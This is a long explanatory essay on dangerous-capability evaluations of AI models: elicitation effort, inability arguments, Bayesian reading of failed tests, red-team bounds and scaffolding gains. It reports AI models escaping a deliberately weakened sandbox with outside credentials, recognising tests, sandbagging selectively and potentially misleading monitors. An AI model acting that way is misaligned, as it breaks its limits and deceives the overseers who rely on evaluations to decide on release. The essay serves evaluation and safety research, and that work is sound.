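# What negative dangerous-capability evaluations say about more capable AI models, and how elicitation effort changes the results

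## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the decisions that rest on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to extreme harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping with a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups run others, often in the weeks before a release. The result is negative if the model does not show the capability or scores below the level that counts as dangerous. Companies treat a negative result as permission to continue training, release the model, or keep their current safeguards. How well a negative result supports these decisions depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, and on whether anyone applies the result to a model other than the one tested.

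### The models and the vocabulary

The models are large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build them in stages. During pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material, which developers use to adapt the model to a purpose, such as writing code, and to make it refuse dangerous requests.

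A prompt is whatever a user gives the finished model to respond to, such as a question or a document with an instruction. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers measure the work they allow it on a problem by counting tokens. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a command, read the output and choose the next command.

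The same model can score quite differently with different prompts, scaffolds and token allowances, so a test score depends on the testers' work as well as the model. That work, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computing power or fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do.

### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early full statement of the idea of tying such tests to a developer's decisions. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable shock to social and political order. They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, and self-proliferation (a model's ability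 to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running).

The central distinction Shevlane and colleagues draw is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure ability, while alignment evaluations measure propensity, meaning whether the model would use its abilities to cause harm. A well-behaved model with a dangerous skill still endangers people if a criminal manages to direct it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule a negative capability result is very useful, because if the model really cannot do the harmful thing, its propensity to cause harm and the strength of its safeguards matter much less.

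A low rate of sandbox escapes in an alignment test is good news about a model's behaviour but provides very little evidence about its ability. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so lost skill is very unlikely to explain the drop.

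Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate models at every stage of training and deployment. The plan relied from the start on using results from weaker models to predict what stronger ones could do. Before a large training run, the developer would test earlier models and small experimental ones to try to forecast the planned model's capabilities. It would repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run, and if the results were worrying, it would delay or pause the run or train a smaller model. Before release, it would use the results to help decide whether to deploy the model and with which guardrails. It would keep testing after release because users find new prompts and developers attach new tools.

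### Kinds of test

Question sets need the fewest resources of any kind of evaluation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses them. AISI asks a model open-ended questions to find out whether it could instruct, coach and troubleshoot for a person in a field such as chemistry. A second language model marks the answers against a rubric from subject experts, and AISI calibrates this automatic marker against human marks. A question set can cover a wide field within days, but it does not resemble the way people use a model, and AISI cautioned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

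In an agent task, evaluators place the model in a scaffold and give it a goal to act on, such as finding a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the model either retrieves the text or does not. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark applies a related principle to real software flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Testers switch safeguards off because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability.

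Evaluators who have timed skilled people on the same tasks can also express the results as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter.

A simulated network attack extends the agent task across many machines. Testers might build a copy of a company's network, start the model on one employee's computer, and require it to find passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. Each stage depends on the one before, so a model that handles every step fairly well can still fail the whole task. When it does, testers can count the completed stages to see how far it got. AISI recommends such milestones for hard tasks, reasoning that evaluators need to know how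 close a model is to a threshold it has not crossed.

Human uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which is what matters for misuse. A trial might give beginners a harmless laboratory-planning task, let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare the plans. These trials are slow and hard to design, and no institute can run them for every capability of concern.

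The resources needed for thorough testing affect which results testers investigate further. AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to expert work that takes several weeks. Concerning or surprising findings at one tier trigger the next, so a reassuring result from the quick tests tends to end the inquiry when testers have put the least work into elicitation. AISI listed how often the lower tiers give false negatives as an open question.

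### From a negative result to a decision

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer sets it before testing so that launch pressure does not determine how it responds to the results. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into capability tiers, which determine the controls that must be in place before further development or deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, which requires the testing team to report any evaluation that exceeds a threshold to senior leadership. A result below the threshold goes through the ordinary launch review.

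Anthropic's assessment of biological risk in autumn 2026 shows how evaluation results feed into a decision. The company uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it ran an exercise in which participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. However, no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty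 of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic released the model on that basis. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model: Fable, open to all users behind strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos, open to organisations that apply and qualify. Anthropic described the safeguards as no weaker than those on the previous Fable. The model still needed protections, but the negative result meant that those for CB-1 were enough.

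Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Claude Opus 5.5, with less new evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and finds that several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 remained. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as before. By contrast, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large jump in ability, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

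These evaluations have no fixed pass mark. The blogger thezvi agreed with the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 but asked what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch the decisive model in advance. The objection seems fair, because Anthropic's threshold describes a capability in words, and it takes judgement to relate a panel's feasibility score of 3 out of 10 to that description. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, so two negative results from the same year may have been judged against different thresholds.

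Outsiders cannot always tell whether an evaluation result influenced a decision. Google DeepMind's framework permits external deployment only after the company has assessed the model against its thresholds and found the result acceptable. Yet the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not establish whether a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

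### Two questions about a negative result

Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, partly because of factors outside the test itself. Evaluators may not have thought of the relevant path to harm, a model may gain abilities from tools that appear later, or society may prove more fragile than expected. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that companies might trust the results too much, and that the system of outside testing was underdeveloped.

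Outside testing has grown unevenly since then. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators still often get limited access, limited information and little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for several companies, had unusually good access to Anthropic in autumn 2026, with about eleven weeks of internal data. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the company's public risk report understated how fast its development was accelerating. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the size of the understatement.

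Two further limits in the 2023 paper go to the inference itself, and they lead to separate questions.

A negative result might not hold even for the same model if someone tried harder to elicit the capability. Shevlane and colleagues pointed to GPT-3, which had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps significantly raised its performance, with no change to the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues also noted that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. AISI said that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

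A negative result may not hold for a more capable successor, because some capabilities appear only at larger scale. This emergence undermines forecasts from smaller models, and more effort on the old model cannot settle the question, because the successor is a different model with its own training. In June 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 did not reach Critical, the highest level of its framework, for cyber capabilities, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. At the start of September, it announced that its next flagship, Astra, did reach that level, as Rediff reported. The earlier result could still be correct for GPT-5.6, but a correct negative result may describe a company's best model for only a few months.

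Reasoning from a stronger model to a weaker one is easier, though it can fail where the weaker model has some particular strength. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic supported a low assessment of alignment risk partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Reasoning from a weaker model to a stronger one requires an additional assumption about how fast capabilities grow. Developers address this with forecasts and with safety buffers, which are gaps between the capability level that triggers an alarm and the level they consider dangerous. Elicitation and forecasting errors can also compound, since a forecast based on an under-elicited score starts too low.

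One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in the system card of 9 November, the company said it believed Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the policy applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration.

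The blogger thezvi disputed the verdict on Mythos 5.2 itself, citing an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes 2, the figures neither establish nor rule out a doubling. Better measurement could narrow the interval, but the filing is based on an expectation about models Anthropic had not yet released. A test of Mythos 5.2 can inform that expectation only with an assumption about how the next models will differ.

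## What a failed test shows about the model tested

A negative result shows that particular testers did not find a dangerous capability when they gave a model particular tasks. Developers usually want to support a much broader claim, that the model could not cause the harm in question, either by itself or with anyone using it. How strongly the result supports that claim depends on how likely several assumptions are to be true.

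### Exhibiting, possessing and reaching a capability

The phrase "the model can do this" has at least three meanings. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines two of them. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, one that does not effectively supply the capability itself.

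Their example is translating single French words into English. Suppose a model answers badly when a tester simply lists the words, but answers well when the tester asks it to imitate a professional translator. The instruction to imitate a translator contains no French, so the model possesses the capability even though it did not exhibit it under the plain prompt. A prompt that includes a French-English dictionary would not count as reasonable, because a model that succeeds only with the dictionary has shown only that it can look words up.

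A model that fails under every reasonable prompt may also gain the capability through further enhancement. A developer could fine-tune it on pairs of French and English words, or connect it to a dictionary, and the resulting system might translate well. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of possessing a capability excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. The definition suits a closed model, which outsiders can only prompt through the company's interface, but it is too narrow for a model that outsiders can fine-tune or whose weights (the numbers set during training) they can download.

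It is often hard to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. For a risk assessment, that distinction matters less than whether an attacker could carry out the same training. If the training takes only a few examples and little computing power, the attacker can get a dangerous system in either case.

A failed test directly shows only that the model did not exhibit the capability under the testers' conditions. One successful prompt would prove that the model has the capability, but to prove that it doesn't, the testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer if a working prompt exists but the developer does not know it. Such prompts can differ from the testers' in odd ways. For example, some language models gave worse answers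 to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### The inability argument

When a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, safety researchers call this an inability argument. It is the most demanding claim a developer can make about a model's weakness, because it has to hold even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes it as the claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published its weights and removed all restrictions. In outline, it has three premises:

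1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause or contribute to the harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed in any of those ways.
3. The testers elicited the model's capabilities adequately, so its failure reflects a real limit.

If all three are true, the model cannot cause the harm. The disputes are therefore about whether a developer can justify the premises.

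Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example in which a model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model would provide dangerous uplift if it raised this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests the model on two sets of challenges, one on discovering vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them, and sets the pass marks by measuring how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model. If the model scores below the apprentice level on both sets, and the developer can show that it elicited the model's capabilities properly, the developer concludes that the model does not provide this uplift. Goemans and colleagues also attach "defeaters" to their claims, which are specific ways a claim could be false despite the evidence for it.

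The developer's threat model may be missing something. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that testers need to cover every path to harm that a malicious user could find, and that an autonomous model might notice paths that no human has considered. Goemans and colleagues partly address this by recommending that developers test the easiest attacks first, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This works well unless the model is unusually good at something people find hard. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance, they rely on monitoring after release and on the developer's ability to take the model offline. That fallback is unavailable once the weights are public, and even with a closed model, the harm could spread before the developer reacts.

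Failing a test rules out a harmful activity only if a model would need to be able to pass the test to carry out the activity. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a developer that assumed this about a class of hacking challenges. The developer wrote that models without the relevant skills were unlikely to conduct autonomous operations or meaningfully assist experts, so the challenges were "effective rule-out evaluations". This may be right for attacks that exploit software flaws, but a model that fails the challenges could still help an intruder who relies on deceptive emails and stolen passwords. In general, a failed test gives false reassurance if the test is harder than the attack.

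Developers can defend their choice of tasks with expert opinion and with experiments on how well scores predict performance in realistic settings. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model performs badly on, and suggest that outsiders check the selection. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer could justify its choice of tasks for assessing misuse, if it understands the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify the choice for a model acting autonomously, because the model may reach the same end without the tested skills.

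Elicitation can fail because the testers did too little or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer argue against each possibility separately. How much effort is adequate depends on the attacker. Modest elicitation may be enough to represent an unskilled attacker, but representing a capable state requires the best known methods. Even those could fall short, because a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose setting the score that counts as dangerous low enough that the model would still be safe if it performed somewhat better in the real world.

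*Safety Cases* also includes the premise that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. The paper argues that better scaffolds are likely to appear after a release and that the developer's testers are unlikely to find the best one. It therefore recommends that the developer show a margin of safety, for instance by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model can complete only a very simple version, the developer can tolerate a good deal of error in the elicitation.

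The inability argument is strong for weak models. *Safety Cases* gives GPT-2, an early and very limited language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It rates the argument as poor for highly capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, and if it did, no amount of careful testing could make the inability argument true.

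### How much a failure should change an estimate

The template by Goemans and colleagues treats each claim as true or false, but they suggest that developers could instead assign each claim a probability and carry the probabilities through the argument. For a negative result, developers can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

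Suppose an evaluator thinks before testing that a model has a 30% chance of having the capability. Suppose also that models with the capability pass the test 90% of the time and models without it always fail. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and 30 of those fail. The 700 without it also fail. The probability that a model has the capability after it fails is therefore 30/730, or about 4%.

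If the testers elicit the models poorly, they might reveal the capability in only 30% of the models that have it. They would then miss 210 of the 300 capable models, and 910 models would fail in total. The probability that a model that failed has the capability would be 210/910, or about 23%. The evaluator started at 30% and would have learned very little, even though the test report would look the same in both cases.

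A failed test multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by the chance that the test would have missed it. That chance depends on all three premises of the inability argument. If the evaluator is 90% confident in each premise and treats them as independent, the probability that all three hold is about 73%. If the test reveals the capability exactly when all three hold, a failed test lowers the probability that the model has it from 30% to about 10%, which is still a substantial risk.

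Running more tests helps if the tests have different weaknesses. Seven independent tests that each reveal a capability 30% of the time would together miss it about 8% of the time, slightly less often than one test that reveals it 90% of the time. However, seven runs with the same poor scaffold would tend to fail for the same reason, so the later runs would add little evidence.

The main difficulty is that testers rarely know how often their methods would miss a real capability. Experimenters can estimate this by planting a capability that only they know how to unlock, then checking whether other methods recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

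Repeated failures put an upper bound on a model's success rate on a kind of task. Suppose a model fails 50 independent tasks. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing all 50 is (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. With 95% confidence, the success rate is therefore at most about 6%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one success. Testers would need about 300 failures without a success to lower the bound to 1%.

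A success rate of 6% might still be dangerous, because an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 45% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 50 has about a 95% chance. The danger depends on how much time and money each attempt takes, whether failures do damage or expose the attacker, and whether the attacker can recognise a correct answer. A failed attempt at an exploit may take a few minutes, while a failed laboratory procedure may take weeks.

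The 6% bound applies only to similar tasks under the same protocol. If all 50 attempts failed because a tool in the scaffold was broken, the testers have learned about the tool rather than the model, however many attempts they made. If the tasks came from a standard set of hacking exercises, the bound covers other exercises of that kind, but applying it to real attacks requires a further argument.

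A change of protocol can also raise the success rate far above the old bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. In the original version of one cybersecurity benchmark, the model exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A narrow confidence interval around the 5% could have been correct for the original protocol and still useless for predicting what an attacker with a better scaffold could do.

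### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from examples like this that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the most out of it. It might succeed with more training, another scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skill while it works.

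They are right that a failed test cannot prove inability. They also claim that a failure on its own is not strong evidence of inability, but the calculation above suggests that it is strong evidence if the test would have revealed the capability 90% of the time if the model had it. The objection then becomes that nobody can justify the 90% figure. This is a serious problem, but experiments could reduce it.

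Evaluators sometimes acknowledge this limit. METR tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on tasks involving autonomy and AI research. They did not exceed the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. The comparison is still useful, because a new model that is no more capable than one already in public use probably adds little risk. However, the comparison is reliable only if the testers elicited both models about equally well, which is hard to ensure if the new model needs a different kind of scaffold.

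*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation narrowly, as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of hidden security holes that a model inserts into a company's code each month. To get the bound, the developer replaces the people or models it does not trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in cannot do serious harm, the people or models it replaces cannot either.

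One use of this method is human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team, a group of testers, plays the adversary. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers the likely lone attackers, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team fails to get dangerous help from the model, the lone attackers would probably fail too, even if the model has abilities that neither group can bring out.

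This argument compares the red team's labour and skill with those of attackers, and it can be wrong about either. A team that works for three weeks may do less than a few determined people who work for a year. The contractors may also have the same training and try the same things, while attackers need only one method that works. The argument is much more convincing if the red team has privileges that users lack, such as fine-tuning access and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

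Barnett and Thiergart accept most of this in principle. They write that evaluations could assess misuse of a current model if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They add that theft of the weights would remove much of the testers' advantage, that testers might not match a state, and that the evaluations of 2024 very probably missed important threats or under-elicited the models. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the phrase "never upper bounds" suggests. A test can bound what an adversary weaker than the testers could get from a model, provided that someone has compared the adversary with the testers, though it does not bound everything the model could ever do.

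The bound holds only while the conditions of use stay roughly the same. If researchers publish a better scaffold, the earlier red team no longer represents an attacker who has it. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and can respond to a worse result. With open weights, the red team would have to match the whole machine-learning research community over the life of the model, and Redwood Research does not think a developer could assemble such a team.

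The other use, generalisation-bounding elicitation, concerns the model's own behaviour. A model might perform poorly in a test and much better in deployment because something in the real inputs triggers the capability. The developer therefore has to build a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the original plausibly could in deployment. Comparing the developer's labour and skill with an attacker's can't show whether this has succeeded, because the risk comes from the model's own behaviour.

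Evaluators commonly prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to assist with all requests, including harmful ones. According to Redwood Research, a developer would need to list the reasons why a model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, a tendency to imitate human limitations, and sandbagging, and then argue that helpful-only training removes the ones that show up across many tasks. If some of the training tasks were dangerous, an aversion to harm would probably appear throughout training, so the training would correct it. But sandbagging could appear only on the few tasks that matter most for the safety decision.

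The developer therefore needs separate evidence that selective sandbagging is unlikely. It could show that the model cannot work out a sandbagging strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Sandbagging on a few tasks may produce a suspicious dip in the model's scores, and training is more likely to remove the behaviour if it is widespread. These checks work best for familiar skills. Nobody knows how well a model should perform at a skill such as controlling its own internal activity to mislead a monitor, so a low score would not look suspicious.

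When it set out this argument, Redwood Research thought that models were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. That judgement needs regular review, because Bengio and colleagues reported that models now recognise tests more often. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform on it, but it would need some such recognition to underperform selectively. If a developer can no longer rule out sandbagging, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. If it trains too directly on that task, however, it will measure a skill that it has just taught. Even GPT-2, for example, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt.

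Sandbagging matters less when the only concern is human misuse, because attackers would have to overcome the same sandbagging as the testers and may be less able to do so. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the concern is a model acting on its own, testers would have to elicit performance close to the limit of its abilities, and that it is unclear how anyone could show they had done this.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

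*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually realistic test of whether language models help beginners with dangerous laboratory skills. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

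The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Their five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used as a research tool. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

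This negative result is weak because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with the models, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. They calculated that, at that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2) and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3).

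These figures can be used in the same way as the detection rates in the calculation above. Suppose someone initially saw a 30% chance that the models doubled the odds of success and a 70% chance that they gave no benefit. After learning only that the trial found no significant difference, that person should lower the 30% to about 22%. If the possible effect were a tripling instead, the 30% should fall to about 10%. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against very large effects than against a doubling, which could still be important.

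The detailed data are more informative than the main measure and lean towards a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

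After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 85%. The interval includes both a moderate disadvantage and more than a doubling of the chance of success. They interpret its upper end as probably ruling out more than a 2.6-fold improvement, but that bound applies to beginners like these, using these models under these working conditions.

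The premises of the inability argument help show how far the result extends. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Models might help with the omitted steps, or beginners might fail at them whatever help they have. The tasks tested physical skill much better than a question set would, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But the tasks were simplified and used a research virus, so they are an imperfect stand-in for making a weapon.

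Elicitation was the weakest part of the test as evidence about skilled attackers. Participants had four hours of training in using language models. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens. 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, which beginners would have had trouble noticing. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so extra use may not have been enough without better prompting.

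The trial measured the help that beginners got from the models, and a more skilled user might have got more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, or applying it to models with added scaffolds and laboratory tools. The participants are much more representative of beginners with ordinary access to chatbots. About 95% of participants with access to the models failed to complete the core tasks, which is fairly good evidence that language models in mid-2025 did not enable such laboratory novices to produce a virus reliably.

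## How prompts, tools and scaffolds change measured capability

Testers can raise a model's score a great deal without changing its weights. They can ask it to reason before it answers, give it software tools, run it in a loop, or collect several answers and keep the best one. When interpreting a negative result, testers can allow for these gains with a margin if a good scaffold adds only a few points, but no ordinary margin covers a jump from 5% to 100%.

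### How each method raises a score

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Prompting it to write out the steps of a long sum lets it use each intermediate result in the next step, instead of having to do all the steps at once. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this step-by-step prompting makes the output up to ten times as long. On two sets of school mathematics problems, it improved the results of Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-weight version did.

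Tools let a model hand part of a task to a program that does it reliably. Researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translation system. According to Davidson and colleagues, it beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on questions about facts, dates and arithmetic. Its translation did not improve, even with the translation system.

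An agent loop lets a model correct its mistakes, such as by reading the error message when a program crashes and fixing the program. ReAct, a simple and widely used scaffold, is little more than such a loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and others compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

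Small details of a scaffold can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the skill under test. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agents often saved their changes in a way that left the scoring program with an empty submission. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

Testers can also collect many answers and choose among them. They might take the most common answer, run candidate programs against tests, or train a second model to estimate which answer is correct. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a "verifier" chose from 100 answers to each mathematics problem. With its help, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion. This method depends on recognising a good answer, so it is much better suited to hacking tasks that a program can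 check than to laboratory work.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different improvements. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues convert each one into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the enhancement does. The calculation has four steps:

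1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* at which a model without the enhancement would match the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step requires a scaling curve, which shows how scores rise with training compute. Suppose that models in one family gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 40%. Testers give this model a better scaffold, and its score rises to 54%. The 14-point gain is 0.7 of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so a model without the scaffold would need about 10^0.7, or 5, times the compute to reach the same score, which makes the compute-equivalent gain about 5.

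Davidson and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for an improved way of training verifiers, which raised a mathematics score by 8 points. In that experiment, using about 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the improvement had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The survey cites an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000, and some enhancements needed less than a hundredth of that. The added running cost ranged from nothing to more than 100 times the original,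 but even the expensive methods are affordable for someone who needs only a few successful answers.

If an enhancement improves a model's performance on a task about as much as five times the training compute would, testers who get a negative result without it have not tested anything equivalent to what an attacker could build by adding it. The equivalence holds only for that task, because a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with almost everything.

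The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and its individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took results from existing papers rather than running experiments. These papers were often written by the enhancement's developers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favoured it. Many estimates are only lower bounds, obtained by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger unenhanced one. Others depend on guesses about the training compute of models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues also had no meaningful way to score a scaffold that let a model do something it previously could not do at all.

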